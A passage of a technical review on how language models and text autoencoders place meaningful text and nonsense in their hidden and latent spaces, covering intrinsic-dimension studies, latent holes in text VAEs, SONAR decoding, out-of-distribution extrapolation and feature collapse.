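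A cloud made of the last token from each string shows how the strings differ from one another. Real passages can differ in subject, style, grammar and what comes next. Shuffling makes most of these properties hard or impossible to detect, so the last tokens have fewer ways to differ.

The hidden states of all the tokens in one document form a cloud that shows how positions within that document differ. The subject and style hardly change from one position to the next, and the surrounding sentences limit each token's possible roles. Shuffling removes these constraints by placing each token after an unrelated one, so the hidden states vary more freely.

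A count with invented numbers shows that both effects can occur together. Suppose each hidden state depends on some properties that stay fixed throughout a text and others that change with position, and that each property that varies within the cloud adds one dimension to it.

| | Real text | Shuffled text |
|---|---|---|
| Properties fixed within a text | 8 | 1 |
| Properties that change with position | 6 | 9 |
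| Dimension across texts (both kinds vary) | 14 | 10 |
| Dimension within one text (only position varies) | 6 | 9 |

Shuffling lowers the dimension across texts from 14 to 10 and raises the dimension within a text from 6 to 9. Real hidden states are unlikely to divide so neatly, but the count also implies that real text should have a higher dimension across texts than within one. Viswanathan and colleagues report this pattern, with values of around 40 across texts and around 10 within them. (Cheng and colleagues describe the dimension across texts only as "of order 10", so these figures are rough.)

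Viswanathan and colleagues explain the difference through shared meaning, but not entirely consistently. They argue that tokens within a document have a lower dimension when their meanings are related, so shuffling raises it. Across documents, shuffled text has the lower dimension, which they attribute to its last tokens having less meaning in common. By their first argument, less shared meaning should raise the dimension.

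The small-spread claim concerns the pushforward distribution, in which each string contributes one vector. The relevant cloud is therefore the one across texts, so the results of Cheng and colleagues support the claim. The dimension within a document describes how much a model's hidden states vary as it reads a single string. Those states could vary widely as the model reads a string of gibberish and still end near those of every other string of gibberish.

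The support is limited because a cloud with fewer dimensions can still take up more room at some scales if it is wider, as in the earlier example of two clouds. Cheng and colleagues' method can't measure a cloud's width because it depends only on ratios of distances. Average distances between the same hidden states would help to show how wide each cloud is.

In the additional test by Viswanathan and colleagues, the last tokens of real and shuffled passages formed separate groups on a t-SNE map of hidden states from layer 11 of Llama 3. Like UMAP, t-SNE gives better evidence about which strings are neighbours than about how large the groups are.

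### Few degrees of freedom, many directions

A cloud with an intrinsic dimension of 10 doesn't need to lie in a flat 10-dimensional slice of the space. Consider a curve with 1,000 coordinates:

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 500t, sin 500t)

The single number t determines every point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But as t runs from 0 to 2π, all 1,000 coordinates have the same variance and are uncorrelated, so a flat slice would need 990 dimensions to capture 99% of the variance.

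Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured linear and intrinsic dimension in Pythia, Llama 3 and Mistral. They defined the linear dimension as the number of perpendicular directions needed to capture 99% of the variance, and estimated the intrinsic dimension from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Like Cheng and colleagues, they represented each string by the hidden state of its last token.

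Their main test sentences came from a template, which let them control how freely the words could combine. The longest version had 12 slots with 50 possible words for each. Filling every slot independently gave a sentence 12 degrees of freedom. Choosing words in fixed groups of two, three or four reduced this to 6, 4 or 3 without changing how often each word appeared. They also made a shuffled version of each set by randomly reordering the words within every sentence.

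The intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10, regardless of the model's width (the number of coordinates in a hidden state). The linear dimension was on the order of 1,000 and grew in proportion to width for both shuffled and original sentences. Training therefore doesn't confine shuffled text to a small, fixed number of linear directions, with the rest reserved for meaningful text.

Lee and colleagues concluded that, by the end of training, the intrinsic dimension reflects how freely meanings combine, while the linear dimension reflects superficial variety in the words. Shuffling a sentence destroys its meaning but keeps its words, so whether shuffled text has a lower dimension than real text may depend on which measure one uses.

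### Fiction has more dimensions than science

Different kinds of meaningful text also differ in dimension. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) analysed texts of at least 150 tokens using Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and RoBERTa. Like Viswanathan and colleagues, they represented each text as a separate cloud of points, one per token.

They estimated dimension from the shortest network of lines that connects all the points in a cloud. For n points spread evenly over a shape of dimension d, the total length L of this network grows as

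L ∝ n^((d − 1)/d)

If the points lie along a line segment, the network is never longer than the segment, however many points are added. If they lie on a flat sheet, quadrupling the number of points doubles the network's length.

In Gemma 2, scientific and technical texts had average dimensions of about 7.5 to 8, news and encyclopedia articles 8 to 9, and opinion, forum posts and fiction 9 to 10.5. The order of the genres was nearly the same in the other two models. Texts with more varied vocabulary tended to have higher dimensions, and texts that repeated words from sentence to sentence had lower ones. Scientific abstracts repeat the same few terms, which probably explains much of their low dimension.

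Pedashenko and colleagues also altered the characters of texts in three ways. In two tests, they replaced about a fifth of the letters with look-alikes, such as characters from another alphabet, either independently for each letter or in the same way every time a word occurred. In the third, they scrambled the inner letters of each word, again in the same way at each occurrence. The table lists the median dimensions.

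| Text | Gemma 2 | Qwen 2.5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.69 | 8.11 | 9.11 |
| Look-alikes, independent for each letter | 9.47 | 9.83 | 7.91 |
| Look-alikes, same for each word | 8.90 | 8.87 | 6.54 |
| Inner letters scrambled | 11.17 | 10.25 | 9.14 |

People can easily read the look-alike versions and can often work out the scrambled ones, so neither kind is complete nonsense, but both contain many unfamiliar sequences of characters. Scrambling raised the dimension by about 2.5 in Gemma 2, roughly the difference between a scientific abstract and a short story, but had almost no effect in RoBERTa. Look-alikes raised the dimension in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 and lowered it in RoBERTa. RoBERTa dates from 2019 and uses context on both sides of a token, whereas the other two are 2024 models that predict the next token. This comparison doesn't show which of their differences matters.

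Dimension is therefore a poor test for nonsense unless genre and model stay the same. It also varies with the kind of nonsense. Among failed outputs from weaker language models, Pedashenko and colleagues found extremely low dimensions for repetitive text and extremely high ones for disconnected fragments. Their main analysis excluded these extremes and kept only texts with stable estimates between 2 and 18.

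One possible explanation is that dimension within a text measures how unpredictable the text is. Viswanathan and colleagues found that documents with higher dimensions were also harder for the models to predict, which supports this. Pedashenko and colleagues disagree because the correlation in their data nearly disappeared once they controlled for text length, except at very low dimensions.

Length can't explain the correlation that Viswanathan and colleagues found, because all their documents had 1,024 tokens. The studies also used different models, texts and estimation methods, so the disagreement remains open. Pedashenko and colleagues show that the link can't be a mathematical law, because multiplying every last-layer hidden state by 10 leaves the dimension unchanged but makes the model's predictions far more confident. Any link must come from how training arranges the hidden states.

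### Would another model put nonsense in the same place?

If the loss barely constrains where nonsense goes, separately trained models might arrange real text similarly but gibberish differently. Cheng and colleagues found that, around the peak in dimension, two passages of real text that were nearest neighbours in one model's hidden states tended to be close together in another's. They did not report the same comparison for shuffled text.

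*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared real and nonsense text across models, but it measured how models distribute their attention over a text's tokens, not where the hidden states lie. Among models that use Pythia's tokeniser, the agreement score was 0.83 for real text, 0.72 for text with shuffled words and 0.60 for random tokens. Agreement was also lower for text with shuffled characters than with shuffled words.

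The paper finds that models agree more about real text than about shuffled words, and that agreement drops further for shuffled characters and random tokens. It treats the sizes of these further drops as provisional because the nonsense samples contained fewer characters than the real ones, but the difference in length does not change the finding about shuffled words.

One would expect this decline in agreement if training constrains a model's response to real text more tightly than its response to nonsense. But agreement of 0.60 is still substantial, so the response to random tokens is probably not arbitrary. One could test position directly by fitting a linear map from one model's hidden states to another's on real text, then checking how accurately the map predicts where the second model puts random tokens.

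## Are the gaps in a text autoencoder's latent space really empty?

The experiments so far encoded strings and examined the resulting vectors. A text autoencoder can also decode a point in a gap. Calling the gap "empty" can then mean that no meaningful text is encoded there, which is the vacancy claim, or that the decoder can't produce meaningful text from it. The second claim can be false even when the vacancy claim is true.

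### How a variational autoencoder arranges its codes

Much of the research on these gaps concerns the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder gives each text x a small cloud of codes, usually a normal distribution q(z|x) with its own mean and standard deviation in every coordinate. At each training step, the model draws a code z from this cloud, and the decoder gives the original text a probability p(x|z). The loss for one text is

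E[−log p(x|z)] + β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The reconstruction term, on the left, falls as the decoder gives the original text a higher probability. The prior-matching term, on the right, compares the text's cloud with the prior, a fixed distribution p(z) that usually has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The coefficient β sets the weight of this term.

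The two terms conflict. If the prior-matching term were zero for every text, all texts would have the same cloud, and the code would contain no information about which text to rebuild. Training therefore balances the two terms, giving different texts different, partly overlapping clouds.

The average of all these clouds is the aggregated posterior:

q(z) = Σₓ P(x) q(z|x)

The distribution q(z) is the pushforward of the training text, blurred by the width of each cloud. A gap is a region where q(z) is very low. Averaged over the training texts, the divergence in the loss equals the information that the code carries about the text plus KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), and only the second term penalises gaps. If q(z) matches the prior except for an empty region with prior probability ε, the penalty is −log(1 − ε), the same as the maximum penalty for an empty region of the sphere in contrastive training. Leaving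 half the prior empty adds 0.69 to the loss, or 0.24 if β is 0.35. A decoder can offset 0.24 by making each word of a ten-word sentence 2.5% more probable, so a model can leave large gaps without raising its loss if they make its texts even slightly easier to tell apart.

The decoder learns only from codes that the training texts' clouds produce. If q(z) is a million times lower in one place than in another, codes from there come up a million times less often. In principle, the loss still determines what the decoder should do with them. The decoder with the lowest possible reconstruction loss is

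p(x|z) = P(x) q(z|x) / q(z)

Suppose there are two equally common texts, with clouds centred at −2 and 2 on a line and standard deviations of 0.5. At 0, halfway between them, q(z) is about 1,500 times lower than at the centre of either cloud, and the ideal decoder gives each text a probability of one half. At 0.5, it gives the nearer text about 3,000 times the probability of the other. The ideal decoder therefore outputs the nearer text almost everywhere in the gap, with an abrupt switch in the middle. It never outputs gibberish, because P(x) is zero for strings outside the training text. A real decoder is trained on so few codes from the gap that it may behave quite differently there.

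### Changing the sentiment of restaurant reviews

In *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, Xu, Cheung and Cao (2020) studied how real decoders behave. They trained a VAE with 80-dimensional codes and a β of 0.35 on Yelp restaurant reviews. Its encoder and decoder were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads and writes one word at a time. One of the 80 coordinates tracked sentiment. Its value alone was enough to classify about 75% of reviews correctly as positive or negative, while none of the others did better than guessing.

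The team then changed this coordinate in the codes of test reviews and decoded the results. Moving it by one standard deviation produced the opposite sentiment only 27% of the time. Moving it to the most extreme value in the training data raised this to 88%, but the new reviews had little to do with the originals. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap in wording, fell from 27.9 to 4.6. In one example, a complaint about a pizza without toppings became praise for a restaurant's service and food in Charlotte.

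Xu and colleagues suspected that the altered codes had left the region where training reviews land. They estimated q(z) by adding up the encoder's distributions for the training reviews, then compared the density of q(z) at the codes of 1,000 test reviews before and after the change. The density dropped more when the codes moved further.

Part of this fall would happen without any gaps. In a normal distribution, moving one coordinate from one standard deviation below the mean to four above it lowers the density about 1,800 times, because the point ends up in the tail. Moving it to one above the mean instead leaves the density unchanged. The fall that Xu and colleagues saw after moves of two standard deviations is therefore better evidence of gaps than the larger fall at the extremes.

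They also tested whether the populated region is in one piece. They sorted a sample of codes by the sum of their coordinates, cut the range of sums into overlapping intervals, grouped nearby codes within each interval and linked any groups that shared a code. The groups formed a single connected network for 100,000 codes from a VAE trained on images of handwritten characters, but formed many separate pieces at every level of detail for the same number of codes from the review model.

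The test used 16 coordinates of each model's codes and a neighbourhood radius of 0.1. Dropping the review model's other 64 coordinates shouldn't create false gaps, because the projection of a connected shape is also connected. The radius is a bigger concern, because at 0.1 even a sample from the prior would look completely scattered, although the prior has no gaps. Near the centre of a 16-dimensional normal distribution, where points are densest, the nearest of 100,000 sampled points would typically be more than 1 away. The contrast suggests image codes are more tightly packed than text codes, but the separate pieces could partly reflect sparse sampling.

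### Filling a triangle

Xu and colleagues then built a model in which codes could move without entering a gap. They split each code into 16 coordinates for broad properties, such as sentiment, and 64 for the remaining details. The mean of the 16-coordinate part had to lie inside a triangle. One loss term kept the triangle's three corners apart, and another pushed different reviews toward different places so that they would fill the triangle. To change a review's sentiment, they moved the 16-coordinate part of its code to the corner for the opposite sentiment.

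The new model changed the sentiment 60% of the time, with a BLEU score of 33.7. In the original model, moving codes by two standard deviations changed it 57% of the time, but with a BLEU score of only 11.7. Density under q(z) barely changed when codes moved to a corner, and the populated part of the 16-dimensional space was connected.

A more direct test of the explanation is to remove the term that fills the triangle. Without it, the reviews covered the triangle poorly, and moving a code to a corner changed the sentiment only 12% of the time. The rest of the model was the same, so poor coverage is a plausible cause. However, the term also encourages different reviews to have different codes, so removing it could have weakened the link between the corners and sentiment even without creating a gap.

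Good coverage also depended on the input. The 16-coordinate part of the model received the average of pretrained word vectors. When it received raw text through an LSTM instead, all the reviews collapsed onto one corner.

### Ten thousand holes per model

Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, argued that such gaps aren't really vacant. They trained five kinds of VAE on each of four datasets, all with LSTMs and 32-dimensional codes, and looked for holes by moving through the latent space in tiny steps. At each step, they calculated

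(distance between the two outputs) / (distance between the two codes)

They counted a code as lying in a hole if this ratio was unusually large, meaning a tiny move changed the output a great deal. They collected 10,000 holes for each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

They then decoded a sentence from each hole and measured its perplexity under GPT, a 2018 language model. For comparison, they decoded sentences from neighbouring points outside the holes, and used an untrained VAE to decode sentences from the same coordinates. The table shows the average perplexities for the simplest of the five models. Lower values mean more predictable text.

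| Training data | Holes | Neighbouring points | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 428 | 386 | 18,241 |
| Yahoo | 872 | 831 | 18,736 |
| SNLI (largely image captions) | 1,569 | 1,529 | 41,247 |
| Wikipedia | 2,443 | 2,357 | 5,377 |

Sentences from holes were significantly less predictable than sentences from neighbouring points in 18 of the 20 combinations, but the differences were small. Both were far more predictable than the output of the untrained model, which produced strings of unrelated words. In the model trained on SNLI, one hole decoded to "the bridge was an old gentleman", which is grammatical but absurd, while a nearby point gave "a married couple is resting". Li and colleagues concluded that the holes contain information from the training text.

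A jump in output can also occur where codes are dense, so these holes aren't necessarily the gaps that Xu and colleagues described. A decoder that always outputs the most likely text must switch abruptly somewhere between any two codes that give different sentences. If the centres of the two clouds in the example were 0.5 apart instead of 4, the most likely text would still switch halfway between them, but that midpoint would now be the most densely populated point on the line. Li and colleagues offer a proof that their measure detects every hole that a density measure would detect. To refute the vacancy claim, they would need to show the converse, that the places they found have low density.

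The comparison with neighbouring points can't settle this either. Each step was a hundredth of the smallest standard deviation of any training text's cloud, so a hole and its neighbour have almost the same density and are either both in a gap or both outside one.

It is also unclear how close the holes were to encoded training texts. Li and colleagues reduced the 32 coordinates to between three and eight and searched inside a small box around a few of those texts. In one three-dimensional search, the box was about 0.1 wide in a space more than 5 wide. But two points close in three dimensions can be far apart in the other 29. Measuring q(z) at each hole would have resolved this, and Xu and colleagues had already shown how to estimate it.

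An untrained decoder is also a weak baseline. A trained LSTM decoder predicts each word from the preceding words as well as from the code, so it may write grammatical sentences even if it ignores the code. GPT-J's stock definitions for vectors that match no token show the same problem. A stronger test would feed codes from holes, from well-populated regions and from far outside the cloud to the same trained decoder, then measure how much its output depends on the code.

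The two studies are therefore compatible. The encoder may map few or no reviews to a gap, even though the decoder produces review-like text from codes there. The ideal decoder does this too, because it maps every point in a gap to some training text. Fluent output from a gap is evidence of how the decoder behaves, but it doesn't show which strings, if any, the encoder maps there.

### Where unseen digits land

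Testing whether the gaps are empty requires encoding unfamiliar inputs, and the clearest experiment of this kind used images. In *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation*, Glazunov and Zarras (2023) trained a VAE only on handwritten 0s and 1s, with every code on the surface of an ordinary sphere. The prior was uniform over the sphere, but the two digits formed separate clusters with a gap between them. When the model encoded 9s, which it had never seen, their codes landed densely in the gap.

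They also developed a score that flags unfamiliar inputs. For each image, they drew several codes from its cloud and measured how much the decoder's probability for the image varied from code to code. A randomly chosen unseen digit, from 2 to 9, had a higher score than a randomly chosen 0 or 1 about 89% of the time. For images of clothing, the figure was 94.5%.

The scores are less direct evidence than the picture of the sphere, because they measure how unstable the decoder is around a code, not how many training images land nearby. In a later experiment on other image models, detection got worse when the team limited how fast the decoder's output could change. They took this as evidence that unfamiliar images land in holes, but a smoother decoder would make the score less sensitive wherever the images landed.

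Unfamiliar images landed in the gap partly because there was little room elsewhere. In ordinary VAEs with unrestricted codes, Glazunov and Zarras found some unfamiliar images as far as seven standard deviations from the centre and others close to it. When they limited how much the encoder could stretch differences between images, it squeezed familiar and unfamiliar images into the same bounded region.

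The shape of the 9 may explain the result just as well as an empty region does. A 9 has a loop like a 0 and a stroke like a 1, so an encoder that has learned to separate loops from strokes could reasonably place it between them, whether or not that region is empty.

If text encoders behave similarly, strings that mix features of different kinds of text should be the most likely to land in gaps. In the crude encoder that averages token vectors, 20 random tokens give a vector near the overall mean, which may lie between the clusters for cooking, law and chess, while a shuffled recipe would stay among the recipes. The digit experiment therefore makes it plausible that some nonsense lands in gaps, but it gives no reason to expect this of all nonsense. It also used a two-dimensional surface, where clusters and gaps are much easier to picture than in a text encoder's hundreds of dimensions.

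### Decoding invented vectors with SONAR

The text VAEs from 2020 and 2021 were small, and larger autoencoders now exist. Meta's SONAR, released in 2023, represents a sentence with 1,024 numbers and can decode them into many languages. According to *SPARTA* (2025), which uses SONAR to generate paraphrases, SONAR is trained to translate sentences, to rebuild them (including from corrupted versions) and to give translations of the same sentence similar vectors. Unlike a VAE's loss, SONAR's has no prior-matching term, so it doesn't directly reward filling the space. Training also includes some damaged input, which the decoder is trained to turn back into clean sentences.

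Its successor, OmniSONAR, has an encoder with 1.5 billion parameters and a decoder with 1.8 billion. According to *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), the decoder's final training uses vectors that the finished encoder produces from real sentences. OmniSONAR's developers also used a contrastive loss, which tends to spread sentences apart but can leave large gaps between them. The larger model therefore still has the basic limitation that its decoder learns only from places where text lands.

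Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, decoded SONAR vectors that were not encodings of any sentence. They interpolated between a sentence calling a restaurant's food terrible and its service slow, and another calling the food excellent and the service prompt. The midpoint decoded to a sentence calling the food excellent and the service slow. The vector a quarter of the way from the negative sentence to the positive one decoded to the negative sentence, with only "at this restaurant" changed to "in this restaurant". This resembles the ideal decoder's behaviour, in which the nearest text dominates, although the midpoint combined the two originals instead of reproducing one.

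They also tried a point off the line between two sentences about planning a journey. They started at the midpoint and moved in a random direction by half the distance between the sentences. In 1,024 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to that line, so the point was about 0.71 of the full distance from each sentence, compared with 0.5 for the midpoint. The decoder wrote a grammatical sentence about "meticulous preparation" for a "pernicious intercontinental journey" that was unaware of "obstacle arrangements". The sentence is close to nonsense in meaning, but it is nothing like random characters or tokens.

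Much smaller displacements could change details. Kersting and colleagues added noise of length 0.03 to the vector of a sentence about government costs, about a tenth of the radius within which they search for neighbouring sentences. Most of the wording survived in all ten trials, but none kept the original range of $7.7 to $87 million, which became "$77–$87 million" in some and "$7,700 to $8,700" in another. The noise may not be the only cause, because the unaltered vector might also decode with such errors. All of these tests are individual examples without scores, too little evidence to estimate how often arbitrary vectors decode to sensible text.

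Meta's Large Concept Model, introduced in 2024, offers more systematic evidence. It generates text by predicting the SONAR vector of the next sentence and decoding it. *Large Concept Models*, by Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, compares several ways of making this prediction, using models with 1.6 billion parameters. The simplest minimises the squared error, so when many next sentences are plausible, it tends to predict the average of their vectors, which may not be close to the vector of any sentence.

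To detect such cases, the team decoded each predicted vector into a sentence, encoded that sentence again, and compared both vectors with the real next sentence's vector. On web text, the simplest version's error rose from 0.204 to 0.261 after this round trip. The error hardly changed, from 0.265 to 0.261, for a version that uses a diffusion process to generate one plausible vector instead of an average. This fits the idea that the averages lie in gaps and that decoding moves them to places where sentences are encoded. It isn't conclusive, because moving an average prediction in almost any direction increases its expected squared error.

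A second experiment with the same autoencoder tested vectors only slightly displaced from real ones. The team quantised each SONAR vector, approximating it by adding entries from 64 lists of 8,192 code points. The decoder's reconstruction score on these approximations was only about 70% of its usual level. Training the decoder further on approximated vectors raised the score. Such training cannot restore information that the approximation removed, so some of the original drop must have come from the decoder's unfamiliarity with the new locations.

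The decoder can also handle vectors that don't come from text if another model learns to place them near text vectors. Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk (2026) mapped the output of a vision encoder into SONAR's space and used OmniSONAR's decoder to write video captions. On one benchmark, the captions scored 39.0 BLEU, compared with 30.0 for the best previous model. But they trained the mapping to align visual vectors with SONAR's text vectors, so the result is little evidence about the gaps.

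*SONAR-LLM* (2025) removes the requirement that a predicted vector be close to a real one. It predicts the next sentence's vector, runs it through SONAR's fixed decoder and trains the predictor to raise the probability that the decoder gives each token of the real next sentence. The vector's position affects the loss only through these probabilities, so a vector could lie where the encoder never puts any sentence and still receive a low loss, as long as the decoder gives the right words high probability.

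## Does nonsense fall into empty regions or on top of meaningful text?

The separation claim is true only if gibberish is embedded where there is little or no meaningful text. A flat boundary separates random letters from English words fairly well in CharacterBERT, but a contrastive encoder that filled its sphere evenly would leave no region containing only nonsense. Researchers have gathered further evidence by giving image and text classifiers out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data, and examining the predictions and the hidden vectors behind them.

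### Falling back on the average

Suppose a classifier had to label product reviews as positive or negative without reading them. If 70% of the training reviews were positive, its best strategy would be to predict a 70% chance of "positive" every time. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call such a prediction the optimal constant solution. For N training examples with labels yᵢ, it is the single prediction f that minimises

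(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f, yᵢ)

They hypothesize that a network's predictions move toward this constant as its inputs become less like the training data. They tested this on seven image datasets and one set of Amazon reviews. To measure how unfamiliar a group of inputs was, they trained a small classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The classifier's score runs from 0.5, when the two are indistinguishable, to 1. Predictions tended to be closer to the constant when this score was higher, under three different losses.

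The evidence on text is thin. The only language model in these tests was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and the unfamiliar inputs were ordinary reviews by other customers. To make them more unfamiliar, the team kept only the reviews the model had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the predictions closer to the constant.

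Kang and colleagues traced the mechanism in image classifiers. Each layer multiplies its input features φ by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, a vector that is the same for every input. The features of familiar images lie mostly in the few directions that W amplifies most, while more of an unfamiliar image's features lie outside them. For example, if W multiplies one direction by 1 and a perpendicular one by 0.1, and b has length 2, then a familiar image with features of length 10 in the first direction gives Wφ a length of 10, five times that of b. An unfamiliar image with equally long features in the second direction gives Wφ a length of 1, half that of b.

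The imbalance grows over successive layers until the output depends mostly on the biases. When Kang and colleagues set the input's contribution to zero at a late layer, the output closely matched the optimal constant solution.

Some unfamiliar inputs instead move a network's predictions away from the constant. For example, when Kang and colleagues added random specks to photographs, a network that estimated people's ages gave higher ages. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Similarly, a string of random tokens could contain "refund" and "terrible", and a review classifier might confidently label it negative. Language models even give definite, meaningful responses to some strings that read as gibberish.

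### What the same pattern would mean in a language model

For next-token prediction, the best constant guess is each token's overall frequency in the training text. A language model that defaulted to this guess would predict much the same broad mix of tokens after every nonsense string. The strings' last-layer hidden states should then cluster, as discussed in an earlier section.

Two inputs can get the same prediction from a classifier and still be far apart in its last hidden layer. With ten labels, the prediction constrains at most nine directions of the hidden vector, so the inputs can differ widely in all the others. A language model's predictions constrain the hidden vector much more. If two contexts produce the same next-token probabilities, the difference between their last-layer hidden states must be perpendicular to the difference between any two output token vectors. With 50,257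 token vectors in 4,096 dimensions, normally only the zero vector meets this condition, so the two states must be identical.

A cluster of nonsense strings would support the small-spread claim, but it might still overlap with meaningful text. The words before a new sentence often do little to narrow down its first word, so the right prediction there is also fairly broad. If gibberish landed near such contexts, it would have a small spread and overlap with text.

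In most language models, layer normalisation would undo a uniform shrinking of the features, but it would not restore the balance between the input's contribution and the constants. Kang and colleagues found similar trends in small image networks with and without normalisation layers. None of these experiments tested a next-token model on gibberish, so any claim about how one would behave is an extrapolation.

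### When predictions diverge instead

Networks can also produce more and more extreme outputs as inputs become less familiar. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Exactness at Inference* by training small networks to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. A ReLU network's function is made of straight pieces, and the last one continues indefinitely. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so the network continues roughly as 6x − 9. At x = 6 this gives 27 instead of 36, and at x = 100 it gives 591 instead of 10,000.

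The result depends on the type of unit. A network with GELU units, which are common in language models, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct answer is 40,000. A network with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

Rocha and colleagues expect a network's output to grow without limit when it can be any number and the network has few input coordinates and no normalisation layers. They accept that networks tend toward a constant under the conditions Kang and colleagues studied, which include high-dimensional inputs and probability outputs. Language models have high-dimensional inputs, normalisation layers and probability outputs, so their outputs seem more likely to fall back toward an average than to grow without limit.

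Text also can't move arbitrarily far from the training data the way x can, because every string is built from token vectors in the same fixed table and its length is limited.

Bounded probabilities can still be extreme, however. Two labels with scores of 10 and 5 get probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%, and doubling both scores raises the larger probability to 99.995%. Rocha and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. A confident prediction is therefore poor evidence that an input resembled the training text.

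### Unfamiliar images on top of familiar ones

A network can also map an unfamiliar input to the same place as familiar ones, which is called feature collapse. Suppose it has to separate two classes of points on a plane, one centred at (−2, 0) and the other at (2, 0). It can do this perfectly by keeping only the horizontal coordinate. But then the point (2, 50), which is far from both classes, is mapped to the centre of the second class.

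van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, found this problem in systems that combine a neural network with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that can become less certain as an input gets further from the training data. It makes its predictions from the network's features, so it can't detect an unfamiliar input that the network has already mapped onto familiar ones.

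The training loss for these systems encourages collapse. It includes the term

log |K + σ²I|

where K contains the similarities between the features of training examples, σ² is the assumed amount of noise, I is the identity matrix and the bars denote a determinant. For two examples with similarity k and a σ² of 0.01, the term is log(1.01² − k²). It is about 0.02 when their features are unrelated (k = 0) and −3.9 when they are identical (k = 1). Once the system fits its training data, it can lower the loss further by squeezing features together. In a two-dimensional demonstration, the network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point from an unrelated area landed among the training data.

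Next-token training has no such term, but it also leaves a network free to discard some distinctions, because it pushes contexts apart only as far as their continuations differ. If the discarded distinctions are the ones that separate a nonsense string from ordinary text, the string will land on top of that text.

### Preserving distances

The remedy is to prevent the network from shrinking or stretching distances too much. If h(x) is the feature vector of input x, the requirement is

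L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs, with fixed positive numbers L₁ and L₂. The inequality on the left rules out collapse, and the one on the right stops tiny changes in the input from causing huge changes in the features.

One way to meet this requirement is to combine residual connections with spectral normalisation. Residual connections make each layer output its input plus a correction, x + g(x). Spectral normalisation limits how far the correction can stretch the difference between two inputs. If the correction stretches differences by a factor of at most c, with c below 1, the layer keeps at least a fraction 1 − c of every distance. This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, the guaranteed minimum after ten layers is about a thousandth of the original distance.

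van Amersfoort and colleagues tested the remedy on systems trained to classify small photographs of animals and vehicles. The unfamiliar inputs were photographs of house numbers. In the table, a detection score is the probability that the system is less certain about a random house number than about a random familiar photograph, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| System | Detection score without distance constraint | With distance constraint |
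|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 |

All four versions classified the familiar photographs with 93% to 96% accuracy, so good performance on familiar inputs doesn't rule out collapse. The constraint may not explain all of the improvement, because the constrained versions also used a different type of network.

Transformers also have residual connections, but developers don't usually limit the corrections in this way. Ordinary language models therefore have no comparable guarantee that unfamiliar text stays away from familiar text.

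### Detecting unfamiliar requests by distance

A text encoder with similar safeguards can keep unfamiliar requests far enough from familiar ones to detect them. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) applied spectral normalisation and an approximate Gaussian process to BERT, which had to recognise what users wanted from a virtual assistant and detect requests the assistant did not support.

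The method detected unsupported requests about as well as a deep ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained networks. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) reports that the method also detects unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary network. Since the Gaussian process measures distance between hidden vectors, the vectors for many unsupported requests must have been away from those for supported ones.

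But unsupported requests are meaningful. A question about train times, for example, would be unfamiliar to a weather chatbot only because its training data covered a single subject. The result therefore shows that a model built to preserve distances separates kinds of meaningful text, not that an ordinary encoder trained on every subject places gibberish apart from meaningful text.

Liu and colleagues want distances between hidden representations to reflect differences in meaning. People can judge whether two recipes are close in meaning, but they have no basis for saying how far "xq7vkzp" is from either. A distance based on spelling can be computed for any string, but it puts a recipe with a few scrambled words close to the original and an accurate paraphrase far away. So their remedy requires someone to decide where nonsense belongs before training starts.

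The measure of distance from the training data also matters. In their formal definition, Liu and colleagues use the average squared distance to all training examples. Suppose half the examples lie at −2 on a line and half at 2. The average squared distance is 4 from the empty midpoint but 8 from either group of examples, so the midpoint counts as closer to the data than the examples do. The Gaussian process in their method avoids this problem because it depends mostly on nearby examples. Its uncertainty would be almost as high at the midpoint as infinitely far from the data.

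The crude encoder that averages token vectors places strings of random tokens near the overall mean, possibly in a gap between subjects. A detector that measured distance from the mean would rate these strings as the most typical, while one that looked for close neighbours could detect that they had none.

Even a good measure of distance from the training data detects whether text is unfamiliar, not whether it is meaningless. Rocha and colleagues trained models on a wave pattern and asked about points far from the training data. For a model that had recovered the exact rule, the training data determined the answers to 56.3% of these questions, but distance-based methods rated those same questions as the most uncertain. A detector based on distance could similarly flag sensible text on a new subject as readily as gibberish.

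### Distinct vectors can be extremely close

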